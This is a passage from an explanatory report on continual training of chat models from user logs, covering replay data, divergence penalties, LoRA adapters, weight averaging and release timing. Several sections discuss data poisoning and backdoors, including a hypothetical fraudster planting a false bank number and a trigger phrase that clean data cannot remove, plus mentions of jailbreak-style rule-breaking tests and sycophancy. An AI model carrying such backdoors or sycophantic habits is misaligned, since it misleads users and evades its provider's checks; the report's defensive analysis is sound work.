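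Marek and colleagues tested two replacements on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, while teaching it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The first was public pretraining data from a different model, OLMo 3. The second was text that Llama itself generated when given only the marker that opens a document. Although Llama had already been trained as an assistant, this text resembled pretraining data, and included the start of a report on a clinical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code.

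With the divergence penalty, both replacements almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. With the ordinary loss, the OLMo text made forgetting worse than using no core data at all. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text on top of the Verilog. The divergence penalty is therefore the better choice for a developer using borrowed data.

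Generated text covers common abilities much better than rare ones. If one text in 10,000 is in Welsh, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten Welsh texts. To find the gaps, Xia, Tong and colleagues, in *Adversarial Latent Embedding Repair for LLM Continual Learning*, search at each step for artificial inputs on which the updated model and the frozen old one differ most. They then train the updated model to match the old one on those inputs. They report better results than the usual methods across two fine-tuning datasets and six general tests.

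Whatever the source of the core data, the program should draw fresh examples as it trains. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated one fixed set of core texts 24 times in *In-Cell Learning*, and the model memorised it. The model's perplexity on test text (e raised to the average loss) rose from 24.6 to 172. Drawing new snippets on every pass prevented this.

They also found that a poor choice of source for the core data can hide forgetting. When the core data came from Wikipedia, the model's perplexity on other Wikipedia text stayed low, at 11.9, but its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from about 28.6 to 46. Core data from other sources kept LAMBADA perplexity near 35. A provider that tests its model on the same kind of text it replays will underestimate how much the model has forgotten.

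### When the model has no room left

Suppose the toy model must also answer a third question using b alone, and the right answer is 1. No values of a and b give the right answer to all three questions, so replay can't help. Real models have a similar limit. According to Marek and colleagues, they can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter.

To test the effect of this limit, the researchers pretrained two copies of a six-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on more Spanish with a divergence penalty. The first copy improved its Spanish without losing English, but the second had nearly reached its capacity and could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same pretraining loss, though replay reduced forgetting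 more than size did.

This matters for chat products because developers often train small models on enormous amounts of text to make them cheap to run. Marek and colleagues mention models trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. But most of their experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so a provider can't use the results to judge how close a large commercial model is to its limit. If a higher λ protects old abilities only by blocking new learning, the model may be near that limit.

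### Replaying earlier lessons

General core data doesn't contain what the model learned from last month's users. Liu, Lu and colleagues measured what happens to such lessons over several updates. They stored a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at four bits per weight and confined all later training to the gaps between the values four bits can represent, so that rounding the weights would restore the original file. They then taught it six sets of 500 facts, one set after another. In one run, half the training material for each new set came from the earlier sets.

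| Set of facts | Recalled when new, no replay | Recalled when new, with replay | Kept at the end, no replay | Kept at the end, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.8% | 54.8% | 19.3% | 84.8% |
| Second | 45.8% | 38.1% | 23.6% | 100.7% |
| Third | 34.3% | 33.6% | 34.6% | 97.2% |
| Fourth | 26.2% | 30.5% | 43.5% | 91.5% |
| Fifth | 21.9% | 23.7% | 58.4% | 92.4% |
| Sixth | 18.2% | 18.5% | 100% | 100% |

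The last two columns give final recall as a percentage of what the model recalled when the set was new. For the first set, this means the model still recalled about 46 per cent of the facts at the end with replay and 11 per cent without it.

Replay slowed new learning mainly on the second set, and the model learned the last three sets slightly better with replay than without it. At the end of training, the model recalled 31.0 per cent of all 3,000 facts with replay and 12.6 per cent without it. When the researchers trained it on everything at once, it recalled 61.2 per cent, about twice as much as with replay.

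The decline from one set to the next appears in both runs. The researchers attribute most of it to the limits their method puts on the weights, so an ordinary update might not show it. The six sets also came from one generator and shared templates, whereas users' conversations can differ a great deal from month to month.

Replay also preserves false lessons. In the run with replay, the model recalled the second set slightly better at the end than just after learning it. If those facts had been wrong, replay would have strengthened the errors. Suppose the judge mistook failures for successes in 3 per cent of the invented provider's January lessons, or about 6,500. If the provider replays a random tenth of January's lessons in every later update, about 650 of those failures return each month. After ten months, the provider's model will have trained on each failure about twice, on average. Replay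 would also refresh a backdoor that might otherwise fade.

Before replaying lessons, the provider should therefore run them through its current judge and auditor, which may catch problems that earlier versions missed. It should also remove lessons that came from deleted conversations or that contain outdated facts, such as last year's tax rates.

Old mistakes can also return if the provider uses last month's model to generate core data or as the reference for the divergence penalty. A model that has learned the fraudster's number, for example, may include it in the text it generates. The provider can avoid this by using the original model, from before any training on logs, to protect general abilities, and screened lessons to protect what the model has learned since. The penalty should not cover the subjects of those lessons, because it would push the model back toward its original answers.

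### How much core data to use

Abbes and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, then 100 billion of French, then 100 billion of German. During the French and German training, they drew 0, 25 or 50 per cent of every batch from the earlier languages. The table gives the 6-billion-parameter model's final losses and its accuracy on HellaSwag, an English test in which the model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage.

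| Training | English loss | French loss | German loss | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 2.00 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 55.3% |
| 25% replay | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 66.7% |
| 50% replay | 1.17 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 66.9% |
| 25% replay with gradient alignment | 1.11 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 68.6% |
| 50% replay with gradient alignment | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 68.9% |

A 25 per cent share of replay achieved most of the improvement, lowering the average loss over the three languages from 1.47 to 1.08. Doubling the share lowered it only to 0.97. Because replay was added to the full amount of new text, a 25 per cent share increased the computation by a third and a 50 per cent share doubled it. Abbes and colleagues conclude that a small share of replay is a better use of computing power than a larger model, but that going from 25 to 50 per cent is not.

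German also improved, even though the model trained on it last and had no time to forget it. One likely reason is that the runs with replay trained on more text, which may also explain some of the gains in the other languages.

Gradient alignment costs almost nothing. Every 500 batches, the program moves the weights most of the way back to where they were 500 batches earlier:

new weights = earlier weights + 0.1 × (current weights − earlier weights)

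This approximately rewards changes for which the gradients of different batches have positive dot products, so that learning from one batch also helps with the others. Replay at 25 per cent with gradient alignment gave better results than replay at 50 per cent without alignment.

Each language in this experiment had about 900 times as much text as the invented provider's monthly lessons, and the risk of forgetting grows with the number of training steps. But small updates can do damage too. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong, while 3.61 per cent went from wrong to right. The provider should therefore count the answers that went from right to wrong, as well as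 comparing averages.

Cho and colleagues also tested replacing new lessons with core data, swapping 59 of the 256 medical questions (23 per cent) for replay. When the replay used answers generated by the old model, the loss on the worst-hit unrelated task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain in medicine fell from 1.17 to 0.49. When it used stored examples with their correct answers, the loss was 0.88 points and the gain was 0.98. Nobody had checked whether the generated answers were right, and each result is an average of only two runs.

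### A recipe from practice

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a complete mixture. Locai Labs, a British company, wanted to teach Welsh, British customs and command-line work to Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters. Nvidia had published the model's training data, so Locai Labs could combine original and generated core data.

| Part of the mixture | Examples | Tokens |
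|---|---|---|
| Records of command-line work | 30,000 | 595.9 million |
| Welsh conversations and translations | 57,500 | 45.7 million |
| British customs and the model's own identity | 3,400 | 1.6 million |
| Core: some of the original instruction data | 15,000 | 52.0 million |
| Core: replies to chat requests, written by the old model | 8,200 | 13.3 million |
| Core: reasoning written by the old model | 2,100 | 3.3 million |

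The company shuffled all the data together and trained the model on it once. The model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 93.6 to 94.0 per cent, and it also improved at Welsh, command-line work and following instructions.

Drayson had earlier tested mixtures on a smaller, four-billion-parameter Nemotron. Training without generated core data lowered its instruction-following score from 88.7 to 86.1, and adding such data brought it back to 88.2. Its mathematics score fell from 85.8 to 81.7 without the generated data and was 81.1 with it. This was one reason the company included original data in the final mixture. But the trials differed in other settings too, and Drayson reports no version of the large model trained without core data, so we can't tell from these results how much of the success was due to replay.

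### Why published shares differ, and how to choose one

Core data makes up 22 per cent of Jupiter-N's examples but only about 10 per cent of its tokens, because the command-line records average nearly 20,000 tokens each. The share in training may have differed from both figures, since the company trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. A published percentage therefore means little unless the developer says what was counted.

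Shares also differ because the developers were solving different problems. A model learning French after English needs more protection from forgetting than one learning from chats that resemble its earlier training. Replay has a greater drawback when it replaces new training examples than when it is added to them. The weight given to core data in the loss matters too. By default, Marek and colleagues used core batches only a quarter the size of the new ones, but weighted them heavily, with a λ of 10. A larger share of core data can also give worse results. In one comparison by Liu, Lu and colleagues, models with 10 per cent general core data both learned more new facts and predicted Wikipedia text better than models with 30 per cent.

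The invented provider has 218,000 lessons of 500 tokens each, or 109 million tokens in all. If core data is to make up a share r of the mixture, it needs

core tokens = lesson tokens × r/(1 − r)

| Share of core data | Core tokens | Whole mixture | Training cost compared with lessons alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36 million | 145 million | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 109 million | 218 million | 2 times |
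| 80% | 436 million | 545 million | 5 times |

Raising the share of core data from 50 to 80 per cent takes four times as much core data for the same amount of user data, so a small set of safety examples would have to be repeated.

To choose among these shares, the provider can train a trial copy with each one, then plot how much each copy learned from the lessons and how many old answers it lost. The provider should then take the smallest share that keeps the losses within a limit set beforehand. Trials on a smaller model take less compute, but smaller models have less spare capacity and may need more replay.

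If the trials favour a 50 per cent share of core data, the 109 million extra tokens would cost the provider little compared with a damaged model. Abbes and colleagues found that share inefficient, but they were training on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### What the core data has to cover

The variety of the core data can matter more than its amount. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on C-STANCE, a three-class text classification task, and again measured accuracy on four unrelated tasks that they had kept out of the replay. Average accuracy on those tasks fell by 4.34 points without replay and by 3.99 points when a single old task was replayed. When four old tasks were replayed, it rose by 0.86 points with stored examples and 1.07 with generated ones. The model learned the new task about equally well each time.

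Replay therefore also protected abilities it did not cover, but only when it was varied. Asking the model to choose which old tasks to replay, based on a description of the new task, helped the four-billion-parameter model but not the two smaller ones.

The core data should include refusals of dangerous requests, because few refusals end up among the training examples taken from users' conversations. The judge looks for satisfied users, and refusals rarely satisfy them, so the model complies in almost all of a month's examples. The core data should also include helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so that the model doesn't become too cautious.

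There is little evidence that this works. Jupiter-N carried out somewhat fewer malicious tasks than the original Nemotron on a safety test called AgentHarm, scoring 73.4 per cent instead of 78.6 with reasoning off and 53.8 instead of 55.4 with it on. But none of Jupiter-N's core datasets was devoted to refusals. Core data can reinforce refusals a model has already learned, but the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained suggest that it may not prevent a model from learning new bad behaviour.

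Rare languages and skills have a different problem, which is that few batches include them. If a language makes up 0.1 per cent of the provider's core data, it supplies about 218 of the 436,000 examples in the mixture. With 256 examples in a batch, the language appears in roughly one batch in eight, and nothing directly protects it in the other seven. Raising it to 1 per cent of the core data puts about one example in each batch on average. The provider can set such a minimum for each language and skill it has promised to support, and raise it for those that decline in the tests.

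### Does core data dilute poison?

Mixing in core data may not protect against attackers, even though it makes their lessons a smaller share of the training data. Suppose all 120 of the fraudster's lessons have got past the auditor. They make up 0.055 per cent of the lessons, 0.028 per cent of a mixture with half core data, and 0.011 per cent of one with 80 per cent. The program still trains on all 120, and Souly and colleagues found that for a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

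The toy model shows why mixing in core data may not remove a backdoor. Suppose it has a third weight, c, that affects its answer only when a prompt contains the attacker's trigger phrase. Core examples don't contain the phrase, so their gradient for c is zero, and adding more of them can't undo a change to c. The divergence penalty can't undo it either, because it compares the two models only on the core texts. In a real model, more of the weights affect answers both with and without the trigger phrase, so clean training can have some effect, though it can strengthen a backdoor as well as weaken one.

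Core data does help when it directly contradicts the poisoned examples. With 1,000 core examples that give the bank's correct number, the fraudster's share of the answers to that question would fall from 80 to about 10 per cent. But the provider would have to know which question he was targeting, and by then it could delete his examples.

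## Updating the weights slowly

Once the mixture is ready, the provider has to decide how much a single update may change the model. Developers often say that core weights should learn slowly, which can mean three different things.

| What is slow | How the provider does it | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| The training steps | A low learning rate, few passes through the data, a limit on how far the model's answers may move | Loss of old abilities |
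| The share of weights that change | An adapter, a few layers or a few memory slots | Loss of old abilities, and changes that are hard to remove |
| The releases | Weeks or months between versions | Releasing a fault before anyone has found it |

A provider can have any of these three without the others. Cursor's five-hour cycle is short, however large or small each update is, and a company that released one model a year could still ruin it with a high learning rate. All three slow the learning of true lessons as much as false ones.

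### Small steps

A low learning rate helps protect old abilities only if the program also stops training early. When the toy model with two weights trained on its new question alone, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 moved weight a from 1 to 1.1. Ten steps at a rate of 0.01 move it almost as far, to 1.096. If the program keeps going, a ends at 2 at either rate, and the old answer is equally wrong.

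Large steps do a different kind of damage, because the gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. At a learning rate of 2.5, the toy model overshoots and its error grows by half with every step. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, found a similar effect when they trained all the weights of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on new facts. At learning rates above 0.000005, the model did worse on both the new facts and the old tests than it had before training.

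Very small steps can also keep the model from learning everything it should. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate correct answers at two learning rates. The lower rate caused less forgetting, but models trained at that rate never scored as high on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

A more direct method is to measure how far the model has moved and stop at a limit. The KL divergence between the old and new models' answers is a better measure than the change in the weights, which predicts forgetting poorly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while changes in the weights explained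 between 34 and 58 per cent. In a similar test with language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent. The researchers measured it on the new task, so a provider could calculate it from the new training data alone, without listing everything the model used to know.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a rough idea of where the limit might lie. They trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to answer safely, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with many settings. Both safety and helpfulness fell as the divergence grew, though less in the larger models. At an average divergence of about 0.3 per token, helpfulness dropped sharply in all of them. For comparison, if a token with a single alternative falls in probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the divergence is 0.31. An average that high across whole answers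 is a very large change, and a monthly update should stay far below it.

Chen and colleagues found that divergence did not always predict forgetting in their own experiments. A provider can treat high divergence as a reason to stop a run that seems to be going wrong, but low divergence doesn't prove that the model has forgotten nothing.

### What a low-rank adapter can change

The weights of a language model sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

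new matrix = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, give the example of a matrix with d = k = 4,096 and an adapter of rank 16:

- weights in W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- weights in B and A: 4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many

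One of the two thin matrices starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. Most programs also multiply BA by a fixed number. The adapter can change every number in W, but not independently. At rank 1, for example, every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. Biderman and colleagues found that ordinary training makes changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter allows.

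They trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on code and mathematics, and measured its old abilities with three tests of common sense and school science. The adapters in this table had a high rank of 256. The new-skill scores are the best each method reached, while the old-ability scores come from late in training.

| Training material | New skill, all weights | New skill, LoRA | Old abilities, all weights | Old abilities, LoRA |
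|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA preserved old abilities much better than full training did when the model was trained on code, but hardly any better when it was trained on mathematics. A lower rank generally meant less forgetting and less learning. On programming questions and answers, an adapter of rank 256 matched full training at 49.8 per cent, while adapters of rank 64 and 16 reached 41.7 and 35.8 per cent after four passes. Even low-rank adapters matched full training in chat quality on a mixture that included ordinary conversations, which is the most encouraging result for a provider.

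*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both methods fitted the new data equally well, which suggests that learning less explains at most part of LoRA's advantage. The advantage disappeared at high learning rates, where LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning.

An adapter can also fail badly when similar examples arrive together. Lin and colleagues taught their model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using batches of paraphrases of a single fact and no replay. The model's score on a test of other questions fell by 89 per cent with full training and by 71 per cent with LoRA.

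Their own method reduced the fall to 11 per cent. It needs a model with a memory layer, a pool of a million slots from which each token uses only a few. For each batch, the program gives every slot a score:

score = share of the batch's lookups that use the slot × ln( (N + 1) / (n + 1) )

N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, in this case 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot used by all 1,000 scores zero, since ln(1,001/1,001) = 0, so the program does not train it. If only nine batches use the slot, the logarithm is ln(1,001/10), or about 4.6. The program trains the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else. Few existing chat models have a layer with these slots, so most providers would have to build one into their next model.

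Penalizing changes to the weights that performance on earlier data depends on can reduce forgetting in an ordinary adapter. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), such a penalty preserved about 4 percentage points of old performance that plain LoRA lost. Stronger penalties preserved more but slowed learning.

Using an adapter does not prevent a model from learning false lessons. A ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits of information. If an adapter stores even 2 bits per parameter, the low end of the range that Marek and colleagues give for whole models, the 131,072 weights above could hold thousands of such numbers.

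### Where to write the lessons

Training a separate adapter for each user keeps any false or private lesson within one account, but it also prevents good lessons from helping other users. The same is true of training a separate adapter for each business customer.

The provider can train **one shared adapter** on all users' conversations. Every user then benefits from what the model learns from the others, but is also exposed to anything bad it learns. The core weights stay frozen, so the provider can undo the update by unloading the adapter.

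The provider can train the core weights directly, or train an adapter and merge it by calculating W + BA once and storing the result in place of W. Merging saves a little computation on every reply, but undoing it cleanly requires a copy of the old weights.

Repeated merging also removes the limit that a single adapter's low rank places on changes to the weights. The rank of a sum can be as high as the sum of the ranks, so twelve monthly adapters of rank 64 can add up to a change of rank 768. A provider that merges every month should therefore not assume that a year's adapters together cause as little forgetting as a single adapter.

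### A nightly update for one user

Dennis and colleagues tested the first option. They took ten software-development conversations written by Claude Sonnet 4 and extended each with three more about the same project. Claude then extracted facts from them and wrote about 20 short exchanges per fact, or roughly 18,000 per project. The researchers trained a separate rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each project's exchanges for eight epochs.

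The comparison method was the one many coding assistants use when a conversation grows too long. A model summarised the conversation to a sixth of its length and continued with new work. It did this three times. The researchers then asked 1,146 questions about the original ten conversations.

| What the model had | Preferences | Corrections | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
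| Third summary and the latest work | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Trained adapter alone | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Whole original conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

The first summary caused most of the loss from summarising, reducing accuracy from 90.1 to 43.2 per cent. Accuracy with training stayed between 80 and 82 per cent as the project grew, because the researchers trained a fresh adapter each time on facts from all the conversations so far.

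This is good evidence that an adapter can hold what one person told a model. But the comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, an external memory containing the same extracted facts. The training exchanges also had the same form as the test questions, and the researchers chose eight passes because that number worked best on those questions.

The study is much less informative about shared weights. Each adapter learned about only one project, so no lesson contradicted another user's. One project fact was the address of an internal database, and making eight training passes over such details would be reckless if strangers shared the weights. Dennis and colleagues also didn't measure general abilities or refusals.

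Their test also rewarded agreement with the conversation, whether or not the conversation was right. One correction they print as an example is that Python's standard library has no `hmac.new()` function, but it does have one. If that mistake were trained into a private adapter, it would mislead only one programmer.

The process costs an estimated $5 per user per night in the cloud, including running the model that writes the exchanges. Training took 1.5 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 8.2 hours on a consumer graphics card. If the invented provider had a million users and updated a personal adapter for each of them every night, it would pay $5 million a night. Personal adapters therefore suit a few heavy users, or people who train on their own computers.

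### One adapter that learns during use

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) kept training a single adapter while the model was running. Their system stores each conversation with a score. It repeatedly draws a random batch of recent conversations, updates the adapter on that batch and loads the new version into the running model.

They tested it on Qwen3-8B with 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. In each scenario, another model tried to talk Qwen3-8B into breaking the rules in its instructions, adapting as its target improved. An automatic checker scored each attempt.

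| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Fall on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| REINFORCE++, a simpler form | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| Self-distillation from feedback in words | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

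Self-distillation here closely resembles the hindsight method that Kleine Buening and colleagues used on logs. It was clearly the best of the five methods, averaged over nine runs each. But all the groups contained the same kind of task, so the small drop in performance on earlier groups doesn't show whether the model kept its ability in mathematics or French. The reliable checker also made learning easier than it would be with real users, who may be polite, mistaken or dishonest.

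A public chat service should be wary of copying the live updates, because each new version goes into use before anyone has inspected it. A provider could still use the same training method offline.

### Methods that imitate sleep

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sleep phase with two stages. The first stage switches on unused parameters in layers that change slowly, and trains the enlarged model to reproduce what the smaller one had learned in its faster layers. In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice material about the new knowledge and trains on it.

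In one test, a model read passages and later answered questions about them without seeing them again. The column for 200 passages gives the results when the model was trained on all of them in one run.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that also writes its own training material | 46.7% | 43.2% |
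| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain came from material the model wrote itself. Dennis and colleagues also had a model restate each fact many times before training on it. A provider may therefore need to write several versions of a lesson to get it into the weights, but doing so also multiplies the harm if the lesson is false.

Behrouz and colleagues also found that the model did worse at answering questions about long documents when its slowest layers changed more often, which supports the idea that some weights should change rarely. None of these tests used chat logs from real users.

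*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) uses "sleep" for a quite different process, in which a model goes over its recent context several times and stores the result in temporary "fast weights" before clearing the context. More passes helped most on problems that needed deeper reasoning. The method is for handling long inputs and doesn't change the shared core weights.

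### Why a model forgets less when it trains on its own answers

Suppose the dental clerk had asked for a formula that allows for 38 hours, and that the model writes a correct one with MAX 60 per cent of the time, a correct one with IF 10 per cent of the time, and a wrong one the other 30 per cent. (The probabilities are invented.) Either of two training methods could make the model write a correct formula every time.

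The first method has the model write many answers and trains it on the correct ones. This preserves the ratio of MAX to IF, so MAX ends at 86 per cent of answers and IF at 14. The divergence of the new model from the old is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. The second method trains the model to imitate an expert who always uses IF. IF rises from 10 to 100 per cent of answers, and the divergence is −ln 0.10, or 2.30. After either method, the model gives the clerk a correct formula every time, but the second changes the model far more.

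Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first result is the smallest change that makes every answer correct. Reinforcement learning tends towards this change because the model learns from answers it was already fairly likely to give. Researchers call this on-policy training, and they call training on answers from elsewhere off-policy.

Chen and colleagues compared training models to imitate correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, with training them by reinforcement learning on their own answers. They then tested the models on tasks outside the training, including refusing harmful requests. The table shows changes in percentage points.

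| Model and new task | Imitation: new task | Imitation: other tasks | Reinforcement learning: new task | Reinforcement learning: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, number puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
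| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, number puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Imitation taught the models to follow instructions better than reinforcement learning did, but it did far more damage elsewhere in every row.

How much a model forgets seems to depend more on where its training answers come from than on the training formula. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate only its own correct answers, drawing new ones as it learned, and it forgot about as little as with full reinforcement learning. When they trained it on fixed pairs of good and bad answers from outside the model, it forgot about as much as with ordinary imitation. That training used a method similar to DPO, so a provider that runs DPO on pairs from its logs shouldn't count on the protection against forgetting shown in the table.

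They also trained their digit network to imitate correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its existing answers. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, which suggests that imitation is safe when the answers are close enough to what the model would have produced itself.

### Do old logs count as the model's own answers?

A logged answer is on-policy only for the model version that wrote it, and only until training changes that version. Chen and colleagues tested the most favourable case for logs by training models on a fixed set of answers written by the starting model, keeping only the correct ones. The models still forgot heavily. When new answers were collected at the start of every pass, the models reached a similar or better score on the new task with little or no forgetting.

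A program can partly correct for older answers by comparing the two versions:

ratio = probability of a token under the current version / probability under the version that wrote it

If a rewarded token had a probability of 0.20 when the old version wrote it and has 0.24 now, the ratio is 1.2. Once the ratio reaches a set limit, such as 1.2, the program stops raising the token's probability. Fallah and colleagues used this correction and still found that training on conversations became harmful as they aged. With REINFORCE++, reusing conversations for up to 25 updates improved results, but training became unstable at 50 updates, which did not happen with self-distillation.

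One pass over the invented provider's mixture of 436,000 examples takes about 1,700 steps in batches of 256. Steps differ in size, so these counts aren't directly comparable. Still, logs from the version that is current when the run starts will probably be well out of date before it ends. Logs from a version two or three releases old are off-policy from the first step.

The provider can avoid this problem by keeping the users' requests and replacing the answers. At the start of each pass, the model in training writes a new answer to each of the 218,000 requests. This number is about 2 per cent of the conversations the service handles in a month, so writing the answers needs only modest computing power.

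The harder problem is that the users reacted to the old answers. The clerk's "perfect, thanks" is no evidence about a formula she never saw, so the judge has to check each new answer against the requirements found in her conversation, for example that the answer must not assume a 40-hour week. When a conversation contains no requirement that definite, the provider can keep the old answer if the current model still assigns it a high probability, and otherwise drop the lesson.

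### Averaging the old and new weights

After training, the provider can also move the core only part of the way to the new weights. Sabbaghi and colleagues list this kind of model merging among the established remedies for forgetting. With a share of one tenth, the rule is

new core = old core + 0.1 × (trained − old core)

This rule has the same form as the gradient alignment that Abbes and colleagues used within a training run, but here the provider applies it once per release. If the provider trained only an adapter, trained − old core equals BA, so the rule merges the adapter at a tenth of its strength.

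Suppose one bad month of training would move a weight from 0 to 1. The released weight moves only a tenth of the way, to 0.1. If training in the following months would return the weight to 0, the released weight falls to 0.09, then 0.081. If later training doesn't affect that weight, as with a backdoor whose trigger nobody else uses, it stays at 0.1.

If every month's training pulls the weight towards 1, the distance left shrinks by a tenth each time, and after n cycles the weight is

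1 − 0.9ⁿ

It reaches 0.52 after 7 cycles and 0.90 after 22, so persistent lessons get through and isolated ones mostly don't. This helps the model learn from corrections that many users make month after month. A fraudster who comes back every month can influence the model just as effectively, but the provider gains half a year to notice him.

This is a linear toy, and real models don't behave so neatly. A weight at 10 per cent of its new value doesn't produce 10 per cent of the new behaviour. Suppose the odds that the assistant gives the fraudster's number depend on the weight through the same function σ as in the DPO loss:

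probability of the false number = σ(−4 + 8 × weight)

The probability is 2 per cent before the attack, 4 per cent after one cycle, 54 per cent after 7 and 96 per cent after 22. Most of the change comes in the middle, so several months with little change do little to rule out an attack. In a real network, thousands of weights act together, and the thresholds could lie anywhere.

The provider can choose a different share, but any choice that speeds up good lessons also lets in more of a bad month.

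| Share of each update | One-off bad month enters at | Cycles for a repeated lesson to pass 50% | Cycles to pass 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 (exactly half) | 4 |

Averaging also makes deletion harder. If a user withdraws a conversation, its influence remains in the old core, which supplies nine tenths of the next one. To honour deletions, a provider can instead train a fresh adapter from the original model each month and scale it down, but then the effect of a repeated lesson never rises above the chosen share.

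### The cost of waiting

A longer interval between releases doesn't make updates gentler. A month's lessons take about four times as many training steps as a week's, so the weights may change just as much over a month whether releases are weekly or monthly. The longer interval lets the program shuffle more lessons together, which should reduce how much training on one set damages what the model learned from the previous one. Mainly, it gives people time to inspect the data and test the result. Monthly releases also give an attacker only 12 chances a year to see whether his latest attempt worked, instead of 52 with weekly releases.

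Besides being faster, shorter intervals keep the logs closer to what the model in training would write, because each update contains fewer steps. Cursor benefits from this, but it can also observe whether programmers keep the code. The invented provider has weaker evidence about most of its conversations and needs more time to check them.

Users keep getting wrong answers while they wait for an update. In an invented example, a mistake affects 5,000 conversations a month, users first correct it on the 3rd, and the provider needs ten days after the end of the month to screen, train and test. The repair arrives about 37 days after the first correction, and the assistant gives about 6,200 more wrong answers in that time. If the provider also gives the new weights a share of 0.1 when averaging them with the old ones, and this mistake follows the same curve as the fraudster's number, the assistant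 will still be wrong about half the time after seven releases.

Facts can go out of date even faster. If a tax rate changes on the 1st, the model will keep giving the old rate for weeks, and by the time an update teaches it the new one, another rate may have changed. Retraining more frequently would help, but Behrouz and colleagues point out that full retraining is too expensive to repeat often and that a series of smaller updates often causes forgetting.

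Urgent repairs should not depend on slow weight updates. The provider can change the hidden instructions within hours, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became sycophantic, add a note to an external memory, or have the assistant look up tax rates each time. These corrections can stay in place while the slower update teaches the model lessons that will still apply next year, such as checking which tax year the user means.

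## Testing, releasing and undoing an update

After a training run, the invented provider has new weights, but all its test results describe the old ones. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that when a safety institute tests a frozen model, it tests what people will use, and its findings hold until the developer changes the weights. If the model then learns something new, the findings describe a model that no longer exists. The essay is mainly about models that learn during use, but a monthly update has the same effect.

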